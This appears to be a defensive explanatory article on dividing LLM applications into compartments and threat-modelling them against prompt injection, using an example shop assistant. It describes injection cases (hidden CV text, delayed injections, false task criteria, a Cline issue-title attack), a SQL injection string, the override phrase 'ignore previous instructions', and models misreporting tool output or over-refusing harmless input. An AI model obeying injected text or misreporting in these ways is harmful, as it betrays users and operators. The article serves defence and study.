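# Compartments and separation of duties in LLM applications, and how they change threat modelling

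## What do compartments, separation of duties and threat models mean in ordinary software?

Compartments and separation of duties are two old ways of limiting the harm that a fault, a break-in or a dishonest employee can cause. A compartment is a part of a system with its own limited set of permissions, which the system enforces while it runs. Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both initiate and approve a sensitive act, such as paying out money. Operating systems have long used compartments, and accounting has long relied on separation of duties. Both now matter for LLM applications, meaning software that calls a large language model (LLM), together with its prompts, stored data, tools and credentials. How far engineers can divide such an application is a hard question.

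### An LLM application, and a shop that runs one

A language model only turns text into more text, and ordinary software does the rest. That software assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets in one call, including the developer's instructions, the user's input and any fetched documents. It may also give the model tools, which are functions the software runs at the model's request, such as querying a database or sending an email. An application in which the model selects the actions and the software carries them out is an agent. Larger applications also have an orchestrator, either ordinary code or another model, that passes work and data between models and tools.

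Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. The injected text can come directly from the user or be hidden in a document, web page or email that the application fetches.

Suppose a shop has a support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders in the customer database, drafts replies and issues refunds of up to $200. In the monolithic version, one model does all of this in one context, under one service account (an account that belongs to a program and not to a person). Code puts each email into the context after the shop's instructions. The model outputs a request for the order record, and code fetches the record and adds it to the context. The model then writes a reply and may also output a refund request, which code pays.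 Every step uses the same credentials, so the account that fetches one order could fetch all of them. The model also decides on the refund with a stranger's email in the same context as the shop's instructions.

In the modular version, the shop divides the same job among several components. One model, which has no tools, reads the email and passes an order number and a type of request to the orchestrator. The orchestrator, which is ordinary code here, looks up that order through an account that can only read orders. Another model drafts the reply but has no access to payments. Refunds go through a policy gate, ordinary code that allows or refuses each proposed action by fixed rules. The order must exist, and the refund must be no more than the customer paid and no more than $200. Only the gate holds the credential for the payment service.

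### Least privilege and compartments

The modular version is based on the rule of least privilege, which gives each part only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs someone must inspect when there is a question of misuse.

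Compartmentalisation applies the rule inside a single program. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a review of 211 research works and 61 deployed systems, defines it in terms of subjects, objects and permissions. A subject is a unit of computation, such as a thread; an object is a thing to protect, such as a byte of memory or a network connection; a permission is an action that a subject may perform on an object. All subjects with identical permissions form a protection domain. A compartmentalisation consists of a policy that separates a program into two or more protection domains and the enforcement of that policy at run time.

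Compartments must be enforced, which is easy to overlook. Source code split into modules that all run under one account has no compartments in this sense. An application whose prompt only tells the model not to use the refund tool has none either, because nothing stops the model from using it.

A designer can divide a system into compartments by code or by data. Dividing by code, such as by isolating an image-decoding library, suits cases where one piece of software is suspect. Many web servers divide by data, running identical worker processes side by side to keep one client's traffic apart from another's. The shop could give its email reader its own compartment, open a new compartment for each customer's case, or do both.

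Compartmentalized systems also differ in which parts trust each other, and Lefeuvre and colleagues reduce the possibilities to three trust models that designers can combine. A sandbox takes privileges away from one suspect part, often the code that parses requests in a web server, to protect everything else. A safebox takes privileges away from everything else to protect one trusted part, such as the code that holds cryptographic keys. Under mutual distrust, neither side has privileges over the other. In the modular assistant, the email reader sits in a sandbox and the payment credential in a safebox.

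All of these arrangements rest on a trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the security claims to hold. It typically includes the processor and the software that enforces the boundaries, and often the operating system's kernel and the compiler. In the shop, it includes the policy gate but should not include the model that reads the emails, because the sandbox is meant to keep the shop secure even if that model misbehaves.

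### The interface and the confused deputy

Compartments have to exchange data and requests, and the interface between them is the weak point. An attacker who has taken over a sandboxed compartment cannot reach the protected data directly, but can still send requests to a compartment that can, so the receiving compartment has to check everything it is sent. Lefeuvre and colleagues call this problem interface safety. Dividing a program into smaller compartments helps with least privilege but tends to weaken interface safety, because the boundaries then run through internal layers that are harder to safeguard.

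The classic failure at an interface is the confused deputy, a privileged component tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy tells a "nearly true" story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler stored usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

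It is hard to say what the compiler should have checked. A ban on output to other directories would have blocked legitimate uses, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever someone added one. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for a given write. He favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name a file and grant the right to use it. The user would pass the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

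The monolithic assistant is a deputy in this position, because it has the shop's authority over the database and the payment service and acts on text from strangers.

### A worked case: OpenSSH

OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, shows why dividing a program can help. Its server once handled each connection in a process that kept superuser privileges, the unrestricted rights of a Unix administrator, until the connection ended. The process needed those rights for only a few operations, such as proving the server's identity with its private key or opening a terminal for the user, but a bug anywhere in the process could give an attacker the same unrestricted rights.

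In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the server in two. A small privileged process, the monitor, starts an unprivileged child process for each connection, and the child handles all the network traffic. Before login, the child runs under an otherwise unused user identity, and its whole file system is an empty directory in which it cannot create files. It must send the monitor a request for any privileged operation. When it needs a signature, it sends the value to be signed and receives the signature, but never the private key.

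The monitor keeps a table of permitted requests, which changes as the login proceeds. At first the child may request only the key exchange parameters and a signature. Next it may only check whether a user name is valid, and after that it may submit authentication attempts. If the child makes a request that isn't in the table, the monitor shuts down. Once the login succeeds, the child exits and the monitor starts a new one with only the logged-in user's rights.

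The change to OpenSSH touched about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. Afterwards, roughly two thirds of the code, including libraries, ran without privileges. Provos and colleagues therefore estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would no longer lead to an escalation of privilege. They called this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Their review of known bugs is better evidence, because the new design would have contained all five that they examined. One of these was in zlib, an external compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it. The slowdown was negligible, with an uncompressed login taking 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767.

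An attacker who controls the child process can still open network connections, try to exhaust the machine's resources, or send malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug in the monitor. Lefeuvre and colleagues report that OpenSSH's sandbox has since stopped attacks through flaws that would have let attackers run their own code, but that researchers have also found faults in its interface. They expect such faults to become the main vulnerabilities if compartments become common, which they are not yet. Among 1,520 Debian Linux programs with more than a thousand installations each, they found at most 56 with compartments. Developers had drawn nearly all the boundaries by hand, and most of these programs had only two or three domains.

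### Separation of duties

In accounting, separation of duties guards against people more than bugs. A clerk who can approve a payment, hand over the cash and record it in the books can steal and hide the theft alone. *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office sets for federal agencies, therefore tells managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting. Where an office has too few people to do this, managers are to design an alternative control. The standards also say that separation cannot absolutely prevent fraud, because two employees may collude.

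Separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, then define system access rights to support the separation. One of NIST's examples is that the staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. Otherwise one person could grant improper access and then delete the record of it.

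Saltzer and Schroeder described a technical version of the same idea, which they called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys, like the one on a bank safe-deposit box, is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock.

Compartments and separated duties protect against different things. A compartment limits what one compromised part can reach. Separated duties mean that two independent parties must fail before a harmful act goes through. A system can have one without the other. OpenSSH has compartments, but an attacker who takes over the monitor needs nobody else's approval. A shop might require two clerks to sign every refund while letting both of them browse the entire customer database. Its refunds are then protected by separated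 duties, but its customer data has no compartments.

Compartments and separation of duties support each other. An approval rule does little if the requester can log in as the approver, so separating duties also requires access rights that keep the parties apart, as the second half of AC-5 specifies. The monolithic assistant cannot meet this requirement because one account both proposes the refund and pays it. In the modular version, the policy gate at least separates these steps, though it is debatable whether a rule-checking program counts as an independent second party.

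### Threat modelling

Saltzer and Schroeder called security a negative requirement, since a secure system must prevent every unauthorised use. Proving that it does would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. Threat modelling is an organised attempt to anticipate as many of those threats as possible. It produces a threat model, a structured account of what a system protects, who might attack it and how, and what its defenders do about it.

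*Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (Tete, 2024) organises a threat model around four questions from Adam Shostack, a threat modelling specialist. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job.

Teams usually answer the opening question with a data-flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, the running programs, the data stores and the data flows between them. They then draw trust boundaries across the flows wherever data or requests pass between parts they trust to different degrees. The monolithic assistant has a simple diagram. Customers' emails come in, text goes to the model and back, and requests go out to the order database, the mail server and the payment service. The clearest trust boundary is where a customer's email enters. There are no trust boundaries inside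 the application, because everything in it runs under the same account.

To work out what can go wrong, many teams go along the arrows with STRIDE, a checklist whose name is made of the initials of six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: posing as someone else, for instance by logging in with a stolen password.
- Tampering: changing data without the right to, as happened to Tymshare's billing file.
- Repudiation: denying an act when no record exists to prove it.
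- Information disclosure: getting data to people who should not have them, such as a server's private key.
- Denial of service: making a system unusable, for example by starting processes until the machine runs out of resources.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining rights that nobody granted, like the superuser rights that OpenSSH's old bugs gave away.

Prompt injection is not listed separately because it is a method of attack, and one email to the shop could in principle be used for several of the six items on the list.

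For each threat, the team then chooses a response, such as adding a compartment or a second approver, dropping the feature, or accepting the risk. Checking the result is harder. Provos and colleagues did it by asking how their new design would have fared against known bugs, which is a fair test but gives little evidence about new kinds of attack. A threat model can also go out of date even if the code it describes doesn't change. Tymshare's compiler was correct when its programmers wrote the part that produced debugging output. By Hardy's account, it became wrong when someone gave it the extra licence, and to notice this, an engineer would have had to re-examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

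## Where can an LLM application be divided, and why is the model itself hard to divide?

The shop can divide its monolithic assistant only at places where ordinary software can block a request regardless of what the model outputs. Several such places exist around the model, but hardly any exist inside it.

### The layers around the model

Credentials are the easiest layer to divide. The payment service checks the key sent with each request, so a component without the key cannot issue a refund, however thoroughly an attacker has manipulated it.

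Tools are nearly as easy to divide, because the code that runs them can refuse a request. The shop can offer a tool in one model call and withhold it in another. It can also make the tool narrow. A function that returns one order for a given order number exposes far less than one that runs any database query the model writes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists excessive privileges and loosely specified tool inputs among the typical weaknesses of agents.

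The orchestrating code is ordinary software, so the shop can split it into processes with separate accounts, much as Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH. If the orchestrator is a model, it can still choose which component gets each job, but an attacker may influence that choice, so the code that carries it out has to enforce the limits.

A document store can apply each user's access rights before any text reaches the model. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Security*, suggested doing this and limiting the tools a model may call according to who is using the application. They doubted that this would usually work, because people make open-ended requests and nobody can list in advance the data and tools each request will need. That objection is serious for a general office assistant but much less serious for the shop, where a reply about an order needs that order and little else.

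Memory here means notes that an application saves after one call and adds to the context of later calls. Code can keep a separate store for each customer, which guards against what Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call cross-user memory contamination. Separate stores do not help if a model reads a hostile email while working for one customer and writes the email's instructions into that customer's notes, because the instructions will then enter the context of a later call.

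A single context has no internal boundary to enforce, because any word in it may affect any part of the output. Developers can label the source of each passage, but the model only learns to respect the labels in training, and nothing forces it to. The shop's only reliable control is to leave text out of the context. The same applies to secrets in the developer's instructions, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would treat as "potentially recoverable configuration, not secure storage".

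### The argument that weights are entangled

The remaining layer is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that are learned in training and determine how the model turns context into output. Zhu and colleagues argued that conventional security techniques assume systems are modular and highly predictable, so that engineers can easily replace a component and describe precisely how it affects the whole system. Language models lack both properties. Their knowledge and abilities may be entangled in the same weights, so changing one behaviour without disturbing others can be difficult. Zhu and colleagues were writing mainly about patching, but the point applies equally to compartments, because no part of an ordinary model has its own permissions. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) observe in *No More, No Less* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give every user the same base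 model with identical weights, whatever the user's task requires.

Zhu and colleagues offered this as an argument and ran no experiments. Researchers have since looked inside models for the structure that it denies.

### Can researchers find an ability inside the weights?

Most of this work concerns two components of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Attention heads move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and feed-forward blocks then process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token.

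Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switched off random groups of attention heads in Llama and Qwen models and used regression to estimate how much each head mattered to a task. Switching off as few as five heads cut performance on one ability, such as mathematics, by up to 60%, while unrelated tasks mostly held up. This shows far more structure than the word "entangled" suggests. But a model that kept those heads and lost most of the others did badly, so the heads were not sufficient on their own. Other heads, which Bair and colleagues call universal, mattered to many abilities.

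Heads can also make a model less accurate. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, removed up to three heads from each of three small models and improved accuracy on all four tasks. Most gains were below three percentage points, but one model's arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. To explain how training could leave a harmful head in place, they analysed a simplified attention model that learns two tasks, one of which needs an input that the other should ignore. They proved that training can concentrate this conflict in particular heads, and that removing such a head helps one task and harms the other. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens in full-sized models. If it does, removing a head to improve one task may harm another.

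Individual facts are also hard to isolate in a model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found small sets of attention heads and neurons that are specific to one fact in one task. Removing the set a model uses for a fact about France in one kind of question may therefore leave it able to use that fact in another kind.

The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model make poor compartments, even though they are separate parts of the model. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested OLMoE, an open model that uses eight experts per token in each layer, by removing the most heavily weighted experts from one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers tested, removing seven of the eight raised the model's average prediction error by less than 0.083 nats, a small amount. Removing two did clear damage only in the last layer tested. This spare capacity helps reliability but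 makes containment harder, because the remaining parts can do the work of a missing one.

The 2024 argument needs softening because some abilities do depend heavily on a few identifiable parts, but it still holds for security. A removal experiment shows that a model needs a certain part for a certain ability, whereas a part is a compartment only if nothing outside it can do the same thing or reach the same data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that transformers can represent the same information redundantly across many components.

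### Models built from separable parts

Developers can also impose a structure during training. A clear example is *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia et al., 2025), designed for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their documents. The developers first train a model on public text. Each data owner then copies this model, adds one new expert per layer, and trains only the new experts and their router entries, on its own machines. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Anyone can then combine the experts into one model, or leave one out.

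Leaving an expert out guarantees that the owner's data has no further influence, because those documents never changed any other weight. An optional extra step weakens this guarantee slightly by tuning the router on public documents chosen for their resemblance to each owner's data. In a test with simulated owners, removing the news expert lowered the quality of generated news articles and left unrelated tasks largely unaffected. The guarantee covers only the owner's data, so the model keeps whatever it learned about news from the public text.

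While an expert is switched on, keeping it as a separate module does not stop the model's users from extracting its training data. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the openings of 10,000 mathematical training documents and counted how often the output nearly reproduced the original. The rate was 0.1% for the public model (which was not trained on these documents), 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 1.6% for a conventional model further trained on the same data.

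FlexOlmo's guarantee depends on freezing the shared layers, which can hurt performance. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety through the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. They found that frozen shared layers made the experts significantly worse, so they unfroze those layers step by step and averaged the diverging copies when merging the experts. The merged model performed well, but deleting its mathematics expert would leave traces of the mathematics training in the averaged layers.

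A developer with one large dataset can aim for a similar result by sorting the data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the model has a shared core and a small extra module for each restricted domain, such as virology or cybersecurity. The matching module learns from all the restricted text in its domain, while the core learned from only about half of the restricted batches in the main experiment. Because the core still learns something from that text, the design does not guarantee separation, but the measured separation was strong. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off gave nearly the same result as training a separate model that had never seen the domain, and a small amount of further training did not easily bring the ability back. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives instruction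 training.

They also tested the more familiar method of adapters, small sets of added weights that software can load for one group of users and not for another. They trained a base model on general text only, froze it, and trained one adapter per domain. If the developers sorted the data correctly, leaving out an adapter is certain to remove that domain's data, as in FlexOlmo. When only half the data was labelled, much of the restricted text went into the base model. Even without the adapters, the model then performed on the restricted domains as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the design with modules. Adapters also generally worked less well when several were active, which is a drawback for a user group entitled to more than one.

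Most developers already have a trained model, and its knowledge is spread throughout it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into new experts and then delete those experts. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, one open model, Qwen3.5, initially scored 83.2%. Deleting the new experts lowered this only to 62.9%, so they also trained the remaining weights to disrupt the model's internal response to such material, which lowered the score to 32.4%. The model lost general knowledge mainly in related biology and health subjects.

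Deleting the experts left a good deal of their knowledge in the model, and further training on ordinary instructions brought some of it back. The score rose to 42.8% when the developers trained the complete model and then deleted the experts. It rose to 63.0% when they deleted the experts first and trained what was left, which anyone who downloads the stripped model could also do.

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, state the difference between a guarantee and a tendency most exactly. They added private experts to two layers of a frozen model. For each request, trusted code that ignores the prompt chose between the public and private experts, defaulting to the public ones if the permission was missing or malformed. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the code should have refused access, including attempts to impersonate privileged users. However, blocking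 the private experts does not necessarily deprive an unauthorised user of the ability they were meant to add. The private experts raised success on one test of tool use from 50.7% to 72.0%, but made no real difference on another (14.4% against 15.0%), so blocking them there withheld nothing useful.

Parts of an ordinary adapter behind a similar switch still ran 1,225 times when the switch was off, compared with about 2.9 million times when it was on. A software switch being off is therefore weak evidence that the weights behind it are idle.

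Rauba and colleagues propose a graded control that replaces weight matrices with products of two thinner ones and, for a low-privilege request, uses only the first few columns of one and rows of the other. The number of columns and rows used strictly limits which computations the model can perform, but which abilities disappear at a given number depends on the training.

### What separate calls to one model share

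The shop can start dividing its assistant without any of these designs. The modular version can use a single ordinary model to read emails in one call and draft replies in another. A call does not change the model's weights, and the model receives only the text that the code supplies. The two calls can therefore have different data, tools and credentials, and the email reaches the drafting call only if the orchestrator includes it.

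The calls still share the model's flaws. A phrasing that misleads the model as a reader may also mislead it as a drafter if the text reaches the drafting call, and a model that checks its own work has the same weakness. The calls may also share stored data. If both write to one set of notes, or one log holds every prompt and reply, a component or employee with access to those notes or that log can see information from both sides of the division. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that leaks from weights, contexts, document stores, memories and logs each need their own remedy. For example, strict access rules on the order database will not protect an order that the application has copied into a log.

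The shop can't see all the sharing that happens. Companies that run models often process several customers' requests together in a batch, and they may cache intermediate results to avoid processing the same opening text twice. A mistake in either could carry data or permissions from one request to another. Huang and Singh treated both as routes of attack. Their system tags each cache with the permission and model version used to produce it, and reuses it only for requests with the same tag. It also tracks permissions separately for each request in a batch.

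Their tests found no private expert running where it should not, but they did not look for one customer's text in another's reply or study leaks through timing. They also found that comparing outputs is a poor way to check isolation. In one comparison, 99 of 100 replies differed from those of the unmodified public model, although the public weights were identical and no private expert had run. They suggest that numerical and scheduling differences between batches may be the cause. A shop that buys access to a model has to include its supplier's cache and batch software in the trusted computing base, although it usually cannot inspect that software.

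| Layer | Boundary available | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Separate keys with separate rights | The service that checks the key |
| Tools | Different, narrow tools for each call | The code that runs the tools |
| Orchestrating code | Separate processes and accounts | The operating system |
| Document store | Access rights for each user or customer | The database or search code, before text reaches the model |
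| Memory | A separate store for each customer or task | The code that reads and writes the notes |
| Context | None within a call; different text in different calls | The code that assembles each context |
| Caches and batches | Separation by request or permission | The software of whoever runs the model |
| Weights of an ordinary model | None | Nothing; training only makes some behaviour more likely |
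| Weights with separable modules | Leaving a module out, which may not remove the ability | The code that selects modules, or the developer who deletes them |

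## Which familiar defences still work when instructions and data arrive as the same text?

Several familiar defences depend on software being able to tell instructions from data. Databases can do this with parameterised queries, and engineers who know the technique from web security often expect prompt injection to have a similar fix.

### Why a parameterised query works

Programs give commands to most databases in a language called SQL. SQL injection attacks programs that build those commands by pasting in outside text. Suppose the shop's website lets customers type an order number, and code pastes it between the quotation marks in `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ''`. If an attacker types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark closes the value early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every order.

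With a parameterised query, the code sends the command with a placeholder where the order number belongs. The database parses this command as a comparison between one column and one value before it uses the customer's text. It then uses the text only as that value, so the attacker's line is treated as an order number that matches nothing. No wording can get around this, because the database never parses the text as a command.

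A model's context has no equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterised query. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that a language model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. If a recruiter uses a model to score a CV, hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve the candidate goes through the same prediction process as the recruiter's request. Zhu and colleagues had also pointed out that a parameterised query requires the developer to mark in advance which text is code, but people often instruct a model by giving it examples, so the model has to infer the instruction from data.

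The shop should still use parameterised queries wherever its code accesses the database. In the modular version, the order number comes from a model that has read a stranger's email, so the orchestrator should treat it as hostile input.

David C therefore advised against treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but David C called language models "inherently confusable" and said nobody may ever fully remove the weakness. Developers can make attacks less likely and limit the damage, but if they can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model. David C also noted that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and warned of a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most applications.

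### Training models to respect a boundary

Developers can train a model to behave as if there were a boundary between instructions and data. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes StruQ, short for structured queries, which is the closest imitation of a parameterised query. Its developers reserve special tokens to separate instructions from data, and train the model to follow the instructions and ignore any that appear in the data. A filter removes the reserved tokens from incoming text so that an attacker cannot forge the markers. The filter is ordinary code and can be strict, but the model has only learned to follow the markers, and training doesn't guarantee that it will. Known handwritten attacks almost never worked on StruQ models, but an automated search for effective wording succeeded in about 60% of cases.

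A related method, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of responses to the same poisoned input, rewarding the one that ignores the injection. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) tested it in AgentDojo, where models use tools to do everyday tasks and the data contains an attacker's text. For one model, the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, while utility fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%. However, the attacks were fixed in advance. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that a larger model trained this way blocked every injection meant to work at once, but 11.8% of delayed ones succeeded. A delayed injection stays in the conversation history until a later, harmless message from the user triggers it. By then, the hostile text is no longer in the part of the input where the model was trained to ignore instructions.

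An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in place of a simple split into instructions and data. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank them as system, developer, user and tool, where a tool message holds whatever a tool returned. Their rule starts from the set of all possible responses, B₀. For each role in order of rank, Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy its instructions, and

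Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows each role's instructions except where they conflict with a higher role's. This settles conflicts, but low-ranking text still has some authority. If a web page contains a request that no higher instruction rules out, the rule as written lets that request shape the response, whereas the value in a parameterised query never has that kind of influence.

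Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that wrote conflicting messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. Short Python programs graded the results. Against people who adapted their attacks, the share of responses that followed the higher-ranking instructions rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one in eight still failed.

Models differ widely in how well they follow such a hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts and found overall compliance ranging from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system's instructions over a user's 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's instructions over text from a tool only 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injection in the tool tests. The scenarios were fixed, so the results do not show how the models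 would fare against an attacker who adapts.

Models resisted injected text in 94.0% of cases when it asked them to close other customers' support tickets, but in only 45.4% when it asked them to misreport what a tool had returned. The shop's assistant might therefore refuse to close the wrong ticket but still give staff a false summary of an email.

Training a model to resist injections can also make it ignore or refuse harmless input. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes a model that processes instruction-like text as data from one that ignores it. Both look secure in a test that counts only obeyed injections, but an email reader that skips anything phrased as an instruction will miss a request such as "please cancel my order". *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links this kind of training to shortcuts that cause false refusals and worse handling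 of harmless input.

An attacker may not need to give an instruction. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) found that StruQ and SecAlign often limited injected goals to a success rate of about 10%, but text that supplied false criteria for the model's assigned task frequently succeeded about half the time. For example, an email to the shop could persuade the model that a late parcel counts as a damaged one, without mentioning refunds.

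### Filters and attack detectors

Conventional filters block input that breaks a rule or matches a known attack. They work as well as ever when the input has a fixed form. For example, the orchestrator can reject any order number that contains anything other than digits.

Free text is much harder to filter. Zhu and colleagues expected rule-based filters and antivirus-style lists to do badly, because attackers can phrase an attack in too many ways, and many attacks still work when translated or deliberately misspelled. David C gave the same warning about blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Developers have therefore turned to detectors, which are usually small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

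*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including four detectors, against attackers who adapt. Its automated attacks proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The study also included an online contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against the detectors, the success rate was above 90% for three and 71% for the fourth. Combining detectors did not solve the problem. Many successful texts looked like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages. Training models to separate instructions from data was no more effective. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, and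 the success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with a benchmark's stock attacks to 96% with the new ones.

These are worst-case figures. The automated attackers had ample computing power and could see each detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the shop could not see. The contest results are harder to dismiss because participants had only limited information about the target. On a comparable subset of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

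Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a lightweight way to stop unsophisticated attacks. Detection may also help the shop once an attack has begun because, as David C noted, attackers will probably have to refine their text over several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls could expose them early. A detector is useful as an alarm, but the shop should not rely on one to decide which emails are safe enough for a model that can pay refunds.

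### Sandboxes

Sandboxing still works unchanged, because rewording an email doesn't alter what a sandbox allows. If the shop runs its email reader in a process that can reach only the model, the operating system blocks every other connection, whatever the email has led the model to request.

Agents are difficult to sandbox because they do most of their useful work through connections to other systems. Zhu and colleagues compared chat systems that browse the web and call live services to Adobe Flash, a browser plug-in that engineers could hardly sandbox without removing features. The shop's assistant has to send email, and a sandbox that allows email also allows an email containing another customer's address. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the general problem, in which the system permits each action individually but the combination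 causes harm.

The remedy is narrower permissions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend lists of approved network destinations, read-only access by default, transaction limits and isolated execution of any code the model writes. The shop could allow replies only to the address on the order. The operating system doesn't track orders, so the shop has to write this rule itself. Sandboxing an agent therefore takes more design work than sandboxing an image decoder.

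A sandbox also has to protect any resources, such as caches, that its contents share with outside systems. According to *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), an unsigned blog post, the researcher Adnan Khan showed in February 2026 that an attacker could compromise releases of Cline, an AI coding tool, through the title of a public issue report. The attacker could use the title to trick a Claude model into installing a malicious package, which would tamper with a cache in the project's build system. The attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

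### Adversarial testing before release

Two habits from ordinary security testing apply directly to LLM applications. Testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and they should count an attack as successful only if it harms something the system protects. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a model producing unsafe text is not the same as an agent sending an unauthorised email. For the shop, an attack succeeds if it extracts money or another customer's data, while a strange reply is a lesser failure.

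Testers have to change their choice of attacks, because a defence's results against a fixed list are weak evidence of how it will fare against the next attacker. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, two defences that rely on careful prompting let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's stock attacks but more than 95% of attacks developed against them. The researchers conclude that failing to break a defence does not prove it sound. They recommend that both people and programs attack the system, given full details of its defences.

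Repeated attempts can beat even a defence that rarely fails. If each email had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A shop may block a sender after a few failures, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than this calculation suggests.

Tests must also cover more situations than before. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends testing with multi-turn conversations, multiple languages, encoded text, tool use and combinations of techniques. A single-turn test would have given Meta-SecAlign a perfect score and missed the delayed injections. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that many suppliers update their models without notice, so results can go out of date even when the shop's own code has not changed.

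The policy gate in the modular version needs none of this special treatment. It has few rules, and the shop can check them with conventional tests, such as a refund of $200, one of $200.01, and one for an order that does not exist. An attacker's phrasing is irrelevant because the gate receives only an order number and an amount, not the email.

### Published baselines

Security baselines list the protections organisations should have in place, which auditors can then check. The most formal one for AI is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard with 13 principles covering design to disposal. Much of it applies established security practice to AI. It requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that its functions need, that developers and operators analyse threats, and that developers keep an audit trail covering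 models, datasets and prompts.

ETSI adapts the older rules in two main ways. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security testing, and it states that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk despite the controls. The introduction names indirect prompt injection as a distinctive risk, but none of the provisions mentions it. One provision does require systems to withstand adversarial attacks. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, the shop could hardly claim to meet that requirement through the model's training alone. It would have to point to limits on what a misled model can do.

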